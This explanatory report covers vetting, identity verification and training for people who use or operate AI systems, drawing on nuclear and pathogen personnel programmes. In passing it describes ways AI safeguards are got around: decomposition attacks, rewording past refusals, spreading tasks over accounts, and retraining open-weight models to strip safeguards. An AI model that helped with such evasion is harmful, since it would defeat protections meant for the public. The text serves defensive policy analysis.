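# Screening and Training the People Who Use and Operate AI Systems

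## Why the people who use and operate AI systems are screened and trained

Most safety measures for artificial intelligence change a model or the software around it, but screening and training apply to people. Screening determines who may use a powerful system, and training teaches those who run or supervise it how to do so. The nuclear power and aviation industries have long used both, as have laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. AI developers adopted them more recently, and some now ask for proof of identity or profession before giving users access to their most capable models.

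Suppose a hospital's security engineer gives an AI model the source code of the patient-records system and types "find vulnerabilities in this code" so that she can repair them. An extortionist who has obtained the same code types the same words so that he can lock the records and demand a ransom. Because the model receives identical text from both, telling them apart requires information about the sender. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), which announced a vetting programme for security work, illustrates the problem with nearly the same request.

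A dual-use request is one that can serve both protective and harmful ends. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives an example from biology, the question of which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher needs the answer, and so does someone who wants to alter a virus to evade the immune system. A developer who can see only the text of the request will sometimes refuse the researcher and sometimes help the attacker. Attackers can exploit that leniency through a decomposition attack, in which they break a question that would be refused into ordinary-looking pieces and collect the answers one at a time.

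The engineer could explain that she works for a hospital, but the extortionist could make the same claim. Wybitul points out that trained refusals and automatic filters both infer the context of a request from what the user has supplied, which an attacker can make up. An identity document, an employer's confirmation or a government certificate is harder to fake, though it can still be faked. Even a genuine hospital badge shows only that someone works there and doesn't prove what they intend to do.

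### Terms

A user is a person or organisation that sends requests to an AI model through an account. An operator is a person who runs, directs or supervises an AI system or another hazardous system, such as a reactor. The hospital engineer is both if she sets an AI agent to scan the network and supervises it. AI companies use the words more loosely. They also call a business that builds a product on their model an operator, and OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) notes that the "user" may be the developer of an application or the person typing into it.

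Screening, or vetting, means checking a person or organisation before giving them access to something dangerous, and sometimes again afterwards. The narrowest form is the identity check, which establishes only that an account belongs to a real person or registered organisation. An access level is the set of permissions that comes with a given amount of vetting. Anthropic's help page *Real-time cyber safeguards* lists three access levels for security work: Defense Access, Red Team Access and Specialized Access.

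Those levels differ mainly in their safeguards, which are the refusals that developers train into a model and the classifiers, separate programs that detect and block dangerous requests or answers. An insider is a person with authorised access who misuses it or lets others use it. The engineer becomes an insider if she sells her login, even though she passed every check honestly.

### Misuse and error

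People who use or operate AI systems can cause harm deliberately or by accident. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a catalogue of practices for developers, defines dangerous capabilities as abilities to cause significant harm through "intentional misuse or accident". People are screened mainly to prevent misuse and trained mainly to prevent accidents.

If the extortionist passes a course in the safe use of AI security tools, he becomes more skilled but still intends to extort. Only a check on who he is and whom he works for had any chance of stopping him. Now suppose the engineer, whose identity, employer and record are all in order, mistakenly points her AI agent at the live network instead of a test copy, and the agent brings down the system that nurses use to look up drug doses. A background check would not have prevented this. She needed practice,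 and perhaps a procedure that made her confirm the target. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, is a similar problem because honest people are prone to it.

Screening looks for bad intent and training fills gaps in knowledge, but some cases don't fit neatly into either category. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) notes that people also remove safety features out of negligence or under competitive pressure. Someone who knows the rule and skips it has neither a criminal purpose nor a gap in knowledge. Certificates also blur the distinction. For high-risk biology, Wybitul would accept government certification to handle dangerous pathogens as a credential. Holders earn it by showing competence, but the developer would treat it as evidence of good faith. It is decent evidence, since few attackers would go through the process, but the certification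 wasn't designed to test intent.

### From identification to withdrawal

Whatever the industry, control over people runs through much the same steps.

1. **Identify the person.** The checker takes in a claimed name and evidence for it, such as a government-issued document, and produces an account tied to one real person or organisation.
2. **Judge eligibility.** The checker adds evidence of profession, employer and intended use, and produces a decision to admit or refuse.
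3. **Grant limited permissions.** The decision goes in, and an access level comes out: which models or equipment the person may use, for what work, under which safeguards.
4. **Train.** An approved person goes in, and someone who has shown that they can do the task safely comes out.
5. **Monitor.** The supervisor takes in records of what the person does and produces either continued approval or a warning that something needs a closer look.
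6. **Withdraw.** A confirmed warning or a lapsed qualification goes in, and reduced or closed access comes out, ideally with reasons that the person can contest.

The order of screening and training varies. Pilots train before they receive a licence, while nuclear employers run personnel reliability programmes that reassess workers' eligibility throughout their careers. For AI models, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, divides eligibility into a policy on acceptable uses and a policy on users, which covers their identity and trustworthiness. The division matters because a user's reputation is not enough to judge whether their project is reckless.

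Each step depends on the others, and the clearest example is the last step's dependence on the first. If a developer closes an anonymous account, its owner can open another within minutes. The UK government gives this as a reason for "know-your-customer" checks, a practice borrowed from banks, which must identify their customers and assess the risk they pose. It also proposes letting users appeal against reduced access or supply evidence that justifies what they did, because safety researchers and attackers can both trigger the same filter many times in a row.

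Withdrawing access also requires the developer to still control the model. Anyone can download and run the parameters of an open-weight model, so the developer has no user account to close. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) adds that further training has already removed safeguards from such models and recovered hazardous information about pandemic agents.

### Screening beside refusals, classifiers and sandboxes

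*Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, sorts protective measures into five groups. The table lists each group with a difficulty the report acknowledges.

| Group | What developers do | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Capability limitation | Filter dangerous material out of the training data, or try to remove the knowledge later | Further training, or material supplied with a request, can put the knowledge back |
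| Behavioural alignment | Train the model to refuse harmful requests | Rewording can get past a refusal, and dozens of harmful training examples can undo the training |
| Detection and intervention | Run classifiers over requests and answers, then block or review what they flag | Attackers split a task into harmless-looking steps or spread it over several accounts |
| Access control | Verify users, set access levels, release in stages, restrict what the model can reach | Checks cost legitimate researchers convenience and privacy |
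| Supporting ecosystem | Share threat information and defensive tools with governments and others | Too much detail gives attackers a guide |

Screening falls under access control, as does sandboxing, which confines a running model to an isolated environment with limited access to networks and files. The two otherwise have little in common, since a sandbox restricts the model no matter who is using it and still helps if the model itself misbehaves. Operator training falls under none of the five groups. The Frontier Model Forum covers only measures on models and systems and leaves out organisational security, risk governance and safety culture, so the five groups are not a complete list of defences and omit much of what nuclear plants and airlines depend on.

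The Frontier Model Forum considers user verification most important when a developer offers a version with weaker safeguards, such as a model that discusses pathogens more freely with verified medical researchers, while everyone else keeps the ordinary version. Wybitul would go further and have models refuse ambiguous requests by default, answering them only for verified users. In his pathogen biology example, basic knowledge is available to everyone, protocols for the gene-editing tool CRISPR require an identity check, and details of viral surface proteins require a biosafety certificate.

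If a developer asks for verification only where it would otherwise have refused, honest users lose nothing, since they can decline and be no worse off. But some attackers will pass the check and get help that was previously refused to everyone, so safety depends on how strict the check is. If a developer asks for verification where it used to answer freely, it adds a burden for attackers and honest users alike. Wybitul gives a rough upper limit on that burden for biology. Even a crude system that demanded verification for every pathogen-related query would affect about 0.85% of queries, compared with the roughly 0.5% that one existing set of classifiers wrongly refuses. He estimated this from usage data and did not build such a system. The average over all queries also understates the effect on people who work with pathogens, who would bear nearly the whole burden.

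According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, specialised biological models, which work on material such as genomes, have no representation of a user's intent and cannot refuse requests. Preventing their misuse therefore depends mostly on controls outside the model, such as deciding who gets access.

### A short history of restricted access

Restricted access to language models began in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator with 1.5 billion parameters, and withheld the full model for fear that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) describes two mechanisms the company had adopted by May. Under staged release, it published smaller versions first and allowed time for study before releasing larger ones. It also shared the largest versions with selected partners. By August it had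 published a version with 774 million parameters, drafted a legal agreement for sharing models and enlisted four research institutions to study misuse and bias. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* also reports conversations with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, which suggests that the restriction could delay access only briefly.

In June 2020, OpenAI offered GPT-3 through an application programming interface (API), which let customers' software send requests to the model while it stayed on OpenAI's servers. OpenAI gave access only to customers it had approved, and it reviewed every application before it could go live. OpenAI (2020) lists the questions its reviewers asked, including how open-ended the application was, how the applicant planned to address misuse and who the end users would be. The reviewers vetted businesses and their products, and considered end users only through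 the applicant's answers.

Shevlane named the arrangement structured access and gave it a theory. A model is both information, which people can copy, and a tool, which they can use without holding a copy. Controlling the information works badly because nobody can reveal just enough of a model to permit only its good uses, recipients can pass on what they receive, and the owner cannot take it back. He cites Microsoft researchers who, worried about offensive output, released a chatbot without the code needed to produce text, but users could find substitute code online. He describes GPT-2's release as selective disclosure of information and GPT-3's as an early case of structured access, because OpenAI could set rules for each use of GPT-3, watch for violations and cut off people's access.

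One objection is that controlling access to models concentrates power in the companies that hold them. Shevlane replies that governments or independent bodies could set the terms of access, and that publishing a model lets people use it freely but gives them no say over how others use it.

Meanwhile OpenAI was loosening its own checks. It dropped the waiting list in November 2021, though OpenAI (2021) still mentions review of applications before launch. By then the company had stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3. It had prepared for political disinformation, but it also found spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. On 1 March 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the end of pre-launch review in a post that Gizmodo (2023) reproduced. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT and Whisper APIs* attributes the change to better automated monitoring, and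 Engadget's *OpenAI will let developers build ChatGPT into their apps* quotes another reason, that "the overwhelming majority of apps were approved". A high approval rate is weak grounds for either keeping or scrapping a check, because it could mean that there were few bad applicants or that the review failed to spot them.

Vetting returned as models became more useful for attacking computer systems and for dangerous biology. The UK government had already suggested in 2023 that developers reserve models with high misuse potential for verified users in established companies, non-profits and universities. The proposals from Google DeepMind, Wybitul and the Frontier Model Forum followed within a few months of each other in 2025. In February 2026 OpenAI began its vetting programme for security work. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) reports that the programme later grew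 to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. In April Anthropic gave chosen companies, including Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, access to its unreleased Claude Mythos model for defensive work (Nolan, *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*, 2026).

Two months later, the United States government also began deciding who could use new AI models. In June, Anthropic withdrew two new models to comply with a directive that barred foreign nationals from using them, whatever their profession or purpose. O'Brien (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that the administration then let Anthropic restore one of the models to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, and that OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the administration had approved. OpenAI complied but said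 that such a process should not become the long-term default. OpenAI has also continued its own vetting. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, the company at first released GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws, only to a small group of vetted customers.

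## Screening people for nuclear and biological work

In the early 1960s, the US Department of Defense set up its Personnel Reliability Program to screen the people who handle its nuclear weapons, according to *Nuclear Personnel Reliability Program* (1992), a review by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress. Civilian nuclear plants and laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens now have similar rules. Because these programmes are old, auditors have had time to count the people the programmes removed and study some of those they missed.

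### How the Personnel Reliability Program works

The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015), a manual last amended in 2022, sorts jobs by the damage a person could do in them. People in critical positions, such as missile crews and bomber pilots, have access to a weapon and know enough to tamper with it undetected, or they can help launch it. People in controlled positions, such as crane operators and armed guards, have access but lack that knowledge, or they protect the weapons. Clerks and cooks without access need no certification.

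Suppose the Navy wants to assign a sailor to a submarine's missile crew. A certifying official, usually his commander, decides whether to approve him, starting with a background investigation. For a critical position, the sailor must be eligible for a Top Secret clearance, normally based on an investigation that closed within the past five years, and investigators check him again every five years. A controlled position requires only Secret eligibility. If the unit needs him before the investigators finish, the commander can certify him provisionally. His pass must then show that he is provisionally certified, and he may not form a two-person team with anyone else who is.

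Medical staff trained for the purpose read the sailor's medical, dental and mental health records, and a doctor or other approved clinician tells the commander about anything that might affect the sailor's reliability. The clinician has to examine the sailor only if the records are inadequate, and that examination includes a mental health consultation only "when indicated". A sailor with an unremarkable file can therefore enter the program without taking a psychological test or talking to a psychiatrist.

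The commander also reads the sailor's personnel file and interviews him in person, explaining that he must report his own problems and his colleagues'. The sailor is subject to drug testing and must show that he could master the job. In certain nuclear command-and-control posts, he would also face random polygraph examinations, according to ClearanceJobs' *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) Explained* (2025).

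The commander then makes what the manual calls "an overall common sense judgment". He weighs debts, unexplained wealth, crimes, drinking, mental illness and security violations against mitigating facts, such as how long ago something happened or whether treatment worked. A few findings disqualify a person on their own, including drug dealing, a severe substance use disorder, any past use of a drug that can cause flashbacks, and the loss of a security clearance. The commander's loss of confidence in the person is also disqualifying, and it can be based on almost anything.

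Observation continues for as long as the sailor holds the job. The commander must watch his work frequently and consider his conduct off duty, and colleagues in the program must report anything that may affect his reliability. If he starts taking a medicine that dulls his judgement, or goes through a period of acute stress, the commander can suspend him from nuclear duties for up to three months, and can extend the suspension three months at a time, up to a year. Suspected suicidal behaviour always leads to suspension until a specialist has assessed him.

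Permanent removal, which the manual calls decertification, is a finding that the sailor no longer meets the standard, whereas a suspension is not a finding against him. The commander must give him written reasons for the removal within 15 working days, and a more senior official reviews the decision. If that official agrees, the removal goes on his permanent record. He can apply to return once the cause of the removal has been resolved. After a removal for alcohol use disorder, he must first complete intensive treatment and a year of strict aftercare, and receive a favourable psychological evaluation.

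### Removals and missed warnings

*Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons* (Abrams, 1991) compiles the Defense Department's annual removal figures. In 1975 the program covered 119,625 people, and commanders removed 5,128 of them, or 4.3%. The rate reached 5.0% in 1978 and had fallen to 2.9% by 1990, when commanders removed 1,900 of 66,510 people. Removals from 1975 through 1990 totaled 66,133.

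| Reason for removal, 1975–1990 | People |
|---|---|
| Drug abuse | 19,863 |
| Mental, physical or character traits | 13,413 |
| Court martial, serious conviction or contempt for authority | 10,660 |
| Poor attitude or lack of motivation (1978–1989) | 10,132 |
| Alcohol abuse | 6,919 |
| Negligence | 5,146 |

Most of the people removed were unfit for the work, and there is no sign that they meant harm. None of the categories of removal is sabotage, theft or espionage, although the convictions may include a few such cases. A technician who drinks on duty is dangerous mainly because he may make a mistake, so the program guards against error as well as misuse.

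The figures also don't measure how many unreliable people remained. Abrams infers from the 1990 total that at least 1,900 unstable people were in the nuclear forces at any one time, but 1,900 is the number commanders found and removed over the whole year. A falling removal rate could mean better recruits or laxer supervision. Abrams found no evidence of laxity and credits most of the fall to drug testing, which the military tightened in 1981.

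Some of the people commanders missed served at the Bangor submarine base in Washington State, where 1,024 certified staff handled about 1,700 nuclear weapons. In January 1989 a Marine guard shot himself in a watchtower after weeks of talking about suicide and claiming to be the reincarnation of a soldier killed in Vietnam. That July a technician who helped control a submarine's missiles murdered an elderly couple. In January 1990 another missile technician killed two shipmates, a pawnshop clerk and then himself. Abrams reports that recent reviews of the men had found no grounds for revoking their certification.

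Colleagues, however, had seen warning signs in two of the three cases. GAO reports that the Marine's fellow servicemen told investigators they had kept quiet because he was always "joking around". Shipmates of the second technician knew that he drank heavily, carried an unauthorised handgun and talked about having no problem with killing. None of this reached his supervisors. A Pentagon official told the auditors that supervisors rarely learned of problems from colleagues' reports, which the rules at the time did not require. The department was then rewriting its directive to require such reports, and they are still required today.

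Commanders had also certified people without explaining why. At one site the auditors read 54 personnel files and found six people who had used drugs before joining, including one who had admitted to using marijuana 20 to 30 times at school. No file recorded why the official had certified them despite their drug use. He may have been right, but nobody could check his reasoning.

Two decades later the complaint was nearly the reverse. GAO's *Defense Nuclear Enterprise* (2017) reports that reviews ordered by the Secretary of Defense in 2014 found the reliability programmes too complex, and inspections so frequent and intrusive that units focused on preparing for inspectors instead of judging their people. In response, the Defense Department cut the standards to nine essential elements and stressed that the commander alone decides. The Air Force moved its guards into a separate programme that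 covers everyone who carries a weapon on duty. The Department of the Air Force's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* explains that the Air Force later revised its own manual so that officials could decide more efficiently. At the end of 2016 the original programme covered 10,603 people and the Air Force's programme for guards covered another 36,464.

During that change, the Air Force reviewed 3,167 security staff whom commanders had earlier removed or refused, and found 2,628 of them, or 83%, eligible. Some of the original exclusions were justified at the time, but injuries heal and rules change. For example, the department had once treated poor job performance after hypnosis as a possible reason to exclude someone. People who stayed ineligible had to retrain for other work or leave the service.

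### Civilian nuclear plants

Power companies screen their staff under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Personnel access authorization requirements for nuclear power plants* (10 CFR 73.56). The rule covers anyone who enters sensitive areas without an escort or who could affect the plant's safety electronically, even from another city. The company verifies the applicant's identity and fingerprints, questions past employers, examines credit and criminal records, and asks people outside the applicant's family and household about the applicant's reputation. Applicants must consent to the screening and can correct errors in what the company finds.

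The plant rule requires every new applicant to take a standardised psychological test. A psychologist or psychiatrist sets the threshold for each scale in advance, and scores that suggest a disturbance lead to a clinical interview. People in the most critical jobs get the interview whatever they score. Abrams listed standardised tests and an interview about emotional stability among the improvements the weapons program had not adopted by 1991, and the program's current manual still does not require them of everyone. The military relies more on commanders who see people at work. Plants also share records of past refusals, which helps when contractors move from site to site.

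Plant workers also have to watch each other for worrying behaviour, and must pass an examination on recognising it before they get access. They take refresher training or another examination about once a year. They must report their own arrests promptly. If a report raises real doubt about someone, the official in charge withdraws that person's access while investigating.

A companion regulation, 10 CFR Part 26, covers fitness for duty. Companies test workers for drugs and alcohol before granting access, after certain accidents, on suspicion and at random. Each year they carry out enough random tests to equal half the number of workers. The regulation also limits key staff to working, normally, 16 hours in any 24 and 72 hours in any seven days, because fatigue can be as dangerous as drunkenness. A separate operator's licence certifies that someone can run a reactor, which neither regulation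 covers.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) enforces both regulations. After the attacks of September 2001, it tightened control over staff access and ordered closer monitoring of people's movements inside plants, according to the NRC's *Access Authorization*.

### Dangerous pathogens

US law calls the most dangerous pathogens and toxins "select agents". Under 42 CFR Part 73, each person needs individual government approval before working with those that threaten human health. Applicants submit fingerprints and personal details, and the FBI conducts a security risk assessment, searching criminal, immigration, intelligence and other databases for disqualifiers listed by Congress. These include a conviction or pending charge for a crime punishable by more than a year in prison, unlawful drug use, commitment to a mental institution, a dishonourable discharge and, for applicants who are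 not lawful permanent residents, citizenship of a state that the US government has designated a sponsor of terrorism. The government can also refuse suspected terrorists and foreign agents. Approval lasts for up to three years.

For this assessment, the FBI searches records. It does not interview the applicant's colleagues or judge the applicant's character, so someone who has never come to the attention of a court, an immigration office or an intelligence agency will pass.

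For a smaller group of agents called Tier 1, which includes anthrax, Ebola, plague and smallpox, the laboratory must also do its own suitability assessment. Since 2013 it has had to assess each person before giving them access, continue assessing them afterwards, and have procedures for staff to report themselves and one another. The regulation lets each laboratory decide most of what the assessment involves. One university may check references and hold an interview, while another also consults an occupational health service.

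The government considered extending a full military-style reliability programme to civilian biology. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, advised against it in *Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents* (2009). The board found little evidence that such measures could predict who would become an insider threat, and feared that they would drive scientists away from the work.

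### The Ivins case

Participants in the debate had one scientist in mind, Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who had worked on anthrax vaccines at the US Army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick, Maryland, since 1980. In September and October 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to news organisations and two US senators, killing five people and making 17 others ill. The FBI came to believe that Ivins had sent them. He killed himself in July 2008 as prosecutors prepared charges, so no court tested the evidence. The Justice Department closed the case in 2010, concluding that he had acted alone.

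A federal judge allowed a panel of psychiatrists and other specialists to read Ivins's sealed mental health records. The Expert Behavioral Analysis Panel, led by the psychiatrist Gregory Saathoff, reported that Ivins had a long history of disturbance when the Army hired him. He had stalked a fellow scientist and stolen her laboratory notebook, and he had burgled the houses of a sorority he was obsessed with. In 2000 he told a counsellor about a plan to poison a young woman.

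The panel concluded that this history should have kept him from getting a security clearance. Much of it was in medical records that the Army could have obtained, but nobody followed up on them. He would have passed a check limited to the FBI's list of disqualifiers, because he had no criminal conviction and the list does not cover people who seek treatment voluntarily.

The panel had an easier task than the Army because its members knew whom the FBI had accused and could read his whole file with that in mind. An official in 1980 or 2000 would have seen a productive scientist who, like many people who never hurt anyone, had received psychiatric care. If laboratories excluded everyone with such a history, they would lose many honest staff, and others would avoid treatment to protect their jobs.

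The scientific case against Ivins is also weaker than the FBI first suggested. Investigators found four genetic variants in the posted spores and looked for them in more than 1,000 laboratory anthrax samples. Eight samples contained all four variants, and investigators traced all eight to a flask in Ivins's care. The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, concluded in 2011 that science alone could not establish where the spores came from. It found the link to the flask less conclusive than the Justice Department had claimed, partly because the same variants might have arisen independently in another culture. In 2014 GAO added that the FBI had not measured the uncertainty in its genetic comparisons. Other people also had access to the flask, and the case for excluding them depends on ordinary detective work.

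There is little dispute in this case that a man with an alarming history worked with anthrax for more than two decades before the letters, while the institution had evidence of that history or could have obtained it. Better screening could have prevented the letters only if he sent them.

### What employers get wrong about insiders

Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan, two scholars of nuclear security, collected failures of this kind in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014). They warn managers not to assume that background checks will solve the problem. Checks miss things, and an employee who was trustworthy when checked can later become bitter or come under pressure. Nothing in the pasts of two Northern Bank employees would have given a screener reason to refuse them, but in 2004 robbers in Northern Ireland took their families hostage and forced the men to help steal over £26 million.

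Their advice on warning signs applies to both Bangor and Fort Detrick. People who see signs that a colleague is dangerous often have reasons to ignore them, although managers tend to believe they would recognise such a colleague. Before Nidal Hasan, an Army psychiatrist, shot 13 people dead at Fort Hood in 2009, fellow officers had heard him defend suicide bombing. His superiors still gave him good evaluations and promoted him. A good report moved him on to another post and spared them the paperwork and possible accusation of prejudice that a bad one would have brought.

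Bunn and Sagan also point out that insiders learn how security works and plan around it. In 1992 an engineer at the Luch nuclear plant in Podolsk, Russia, stole about 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium by taking small amounts that fell within the losses the plant's accountants expected. Bunn and Sagan recommend several independent layers of protection, so that passing a check years earlier is not enough to let someone steal. The weapons program's two-person teams are one such layer, because they still work when one member has fooled everybody.

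### The base rate

Even a check that is right nearly all the time will mostly flag honest people if malicious ones are rare enough. Suppose 100,000 people apply for sensitive work and 10 of them are malicious. The check catches 90% of the malicious applicants and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It therefore catches 9 malicious applicants, misses 1, and flags about 1,000 of the 99,990 honest ones. Only 9 of the roughly 1,009 people flagged are malicious, which is less than 1%.

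Bayes' formula gives the same answer for any set of numbers. Write M for malicious, H for honest and F for flagged, and let P(M | F) be the probability that a flagged person is malicious:

P(M | F) = P(F | M) × P(M) ÷ [P(F | M) × P(M) + P(F | H) × P(H)]

P(M), the base rate, is 10 in 100,000, or 0.0001, and P(H) is 0.9999. The probability that a flagged applicant is malicious is therefore 0.9 × 0.0001 ÷ (0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.9999), or about 0.89%. Catching all 10 malicious applicants would raise this only to about 1%, while cutting the false positive rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to about 8%. When the base rate is very low, reducing false positives improves the accuracy of a flag far more than catching the last few malicious applicants.

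The check can still be useful. An employer who rejected everyone it flagged would be left with 1 malicious person among about 99,000 applicants, compared with 10 among 100,000 before. This would remove nine-tenths of the danger while turning away 1% of honest applicants. That could be worthwhile for a post with access to nuclear weapons, where there are other candidates and a rejected applicant can do something else, but a flag would be a poor basis for accusing anybody. The same reasoning applies to an AI company that runs background checks on its staff.

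All of this assumes we know how accurate the check is. Nobody knows whether real vetting catches 90% of malicious applicants, because there are too few known cases to measure it and the malicious applicants who pass don't reveal themselves.

Polygraph examinations are a partial exception, since researchers have tested them in experiments. In *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), the National Research Council considered a hypothetical agency with 10,000 employees, 10 of whom were spies. The council assumed a test more accurate than the evidence on screening supported and compared two thresholds for failing it.

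| Threshold | Spies who fail | Spies who pass | Honest staff who fail | Honest staff who pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set to catch most spies | 8 | 2 | 1,598 | 8,392 |
| Set to spare honest staff | 2 | 8 | 39 | 9,951 |

With the strict threshold, the agency would have to investigate 1,606 people to find 8 spies, and about 99.5% of those who failed would be honest. With the lenient threshold, it would suspect only 41 people, but 8 of the 10 spies would pass the test and keep working. Changing the threshold reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other, so reducing both requires a better test.

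The council concluded that polygraphs were not accurate enough for federal agencies to rely on in screening employees. It also warned that trusting them too much could endanger security, because officials may relax other precautions around people who have passed. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who began spying for Moscow in 1985, passed polygraph tests in 1986 and 1991. The random polygraph tests for nuclear command-and-control staff have the same weakness, though that program also uses other checks.

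### Deterrence, disqualifiers and second looks

Defenders of screening reply that it is meant to do more than catch people who hide malicious intent. It may also discourage bad applicants from applying, exclude people with known disqualifiers, and help officials decide where to look more closely. The evidence for these effects is uneven.

Drug testing provides the best evidence of deterrence. In a 1980 survey that Abrams cites, 27% of US military personnel had used drugs in the past month. The following year, the forces adopted widespread urine tests and a zero-tolerance policy. By 1985 the figure was about 14% among personnel aged 18 to 25, compared with 29% of civilians of that age. The drop from 27% to 14% probably understates the fall, because the 1980 survey covered all ages and young people used drugs most. A general change in habits is an unlikely explanation, because civilians and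 soldiers had reported similar rates in the early surveys.

A urine test detects drug use, a common habit, with good accuracy, and soldiers know they will be tested again. Someone planning a single act of sabotage carries no such trace, and may correctly judge that the interview will not expose him. The National Research Council thought it plausible that polygraphs deter some spies but found no good measure of how many. In experiments, people confess more readily when they believe a machine can detect their lies, even if the machine is fake. The effect depends on that belief, which trained spies are among the least likely to hold.

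Screening can also deter honest people. Dias and colleagues (2010) studied US research on anthrax and Ebola before and after Congress tightened the law on select agents. Afterwards, scientists published two to five times fewer papers per million dollars of funding. The study could not separate the effect of screening people from that of new locks, inventories and inspections, so it gives only an upper limit on how much screening reduced output.

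Disqualifiers are easier to check, since an official can look up a conviction without guessing at anyone's intentions. Such checks do find people. GAO reports that 539 of the 3,167 Air Force security staff reviewed in 2016 still failed the standard. Nobody has shown how many of them would have caused harm. Excluding a convicted drug dealer from guarding nuclear weapons is defensible without such proof, but it offers little protection from a person with a clean record. The missile technicians at Bangor passed, and Ivins had no disqualifier on the FBI's list.

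A second check can greatly increase the share of flagged applicants who are malicious. Suppose investigators examine the 1,009 flagged applicants with another check that is as accurate as the first and makes its mistakes independently. They would confirm about 8 of the 9 malicious applicants and wrongly confirm about 10 of the 1,000 honest ones. Nearly half of those flagged twice would be malicious, up from less than 1% of those flagged once. However, about 2 of the original 10 malicious applicants would get through instead of 1, and investigators would have to do 1,009 more inquiries.

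Civilian plants give everyone a cheap psychological test and interview those with worrying scores. In practice, though, such checks are seldom independent. If the investigator and the psychologist both rely on what the applicant chooses to disclose, a good liar will get past them, and both will have concerns about an honest person with an odd history. Reports from colleagues would add information that doesn't come from the applicant. At Bangor, colleagues had this information but didn't report it, so no second review began.

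## Checking who a user is

Before an AI company can judge a user's reliability, it has to find out whether a real person is behind the account, and who that person is. It usually starts with an email address, a payment card and whatever the customer has typed, whereas a nuclear plant meets the people it screens and can call their former employers.

### One check from start to finish

Suppose the hospital's security engineer tries to use a restricted feature of Anthropic's Claude and sees a prompt to verify her identity. According to Anthropic's help page *Identity verification on Claude*, an outside company, Persona Identities, runs the check. The engineer needs a government-issued photo ID and a phone or computer with a camera, and the check usually takes less than five minutes.

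The engineer first presents an identity document. Anthropic accepts an original passport, driving licence or identity card from most countries if it is legible and undamaged. It refuses photocopies, scans, screenshots and photographs of photographs, which are easier to alter than a physical card. It also refuses licences stored on a phone, temporary paper IDs, student cards, bank cards and employee badges. She therefore cannot use her hospital badge at this stage, and any evidence of her profession needs a separate check.

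Persona may then ask for a live selfie. A document alone shows that the person named on it exists, but a thief could photograph it too. The selfie lets the checker compare the user's face with the one on the document. Face-matching software typically scores how similar the two faces are, and the checker sets the score needed to pass. As with a polygraph, a stricter threshold stops more impostors but also fails more honest people, such as those who have aged since the photograph or are in poor light.

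If the engineer fails, she can try again. Anthropic says better lighting or a different document solves most failures. If she runs out of attempts, she can ask staff to review her case. Even if she passes, Anthropic may ban her for repeatedly breaking its usage policy, opening the account in a country it doesn't serve, or being under 18. She can appeal by logging in to the banned account and filling in a form, and the company's safeguards team can then investigate.

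Persona stores the ID and the selfie. Anthropic is the data controller, which means it decides how Persona may use the images and how long Persona keeps them. Anthropic's staff can view the records on Persona's platform, for instance to decide an appeal, but Anthropic says it does not copy the images to its own systems.

OpenAI also uses Persona to verify individuals who want fewer refusals in security work. Its vetting programme for that work, Trusted Access for Cyber, is now called Daybreak. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, applicants go through a government ID check, know-your-customer checks and an assessment of other signals, such as the health of their device. OpenAI rejects anyone the check shows to be under 18 and does not offer the programme in every region.

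A rejected applicant has less recourse at OpenAI, where the system may offer another attempt but support staff cannot override a decision or describe the checks behind it. Sailors removed from nuclear duties, by contrast, get written reasons. Secrecy makes some sense because forgers would use an explanation to correct their mistakes, but it also means that an honest applicant whose documents the software misread may never learn what to fix.

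The company can also make mistakes. OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process, removed access from the affected individual accounts and asked their owners to reapply. It apologised for the error but did not guarantee that those who reapplied would regain access.

### What a pass proves

When the engineer passes the check, the developer has good evidence that a living person who resembles the photograph on an official document controlled the account for a few minutes. The developer doesn't learn whether she works at a hospital or what she plans to do with the model, so the extortionist will also pass if his passport is genuine.

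Verification may still deter the extortionist, because it attaches his legal name to everything he types and the police can ask for that name. If the developer bans him and refuses to verify the same person twice, he needs somebody else's identity to return. He might steal or forge one, or borrow one from a willing accomplice. Each is possible (employers already encounter job applicants with false identities), but each takes more effort than opening another anonymous account.

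### Keeping the account tied to the person

Someone else could use the engineer's account after she passes the identity check, by stealing her password or buying it from her. OpenAI therefore requires individuals in Daybreak to sign in with a hardware security key, a small device that plugs into a computer or communicates with a phone at close range. They must set up the key before starting the identity check.

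The key has to meet FIDO2, an industry standard for signing in without a password. When the engineer registers the key, it generates two linked numbers, gives the public one to OpenAI and keeps the private one, which never leaves the device. At each sign-in, OpenAI sends a new random challenge, the key signs it with the private number, and OpenAI checks the signature with the public one. The engineer has no password to type into a fake website, and an intercepted signature won't work for the next sign-in because the challenge will be different.

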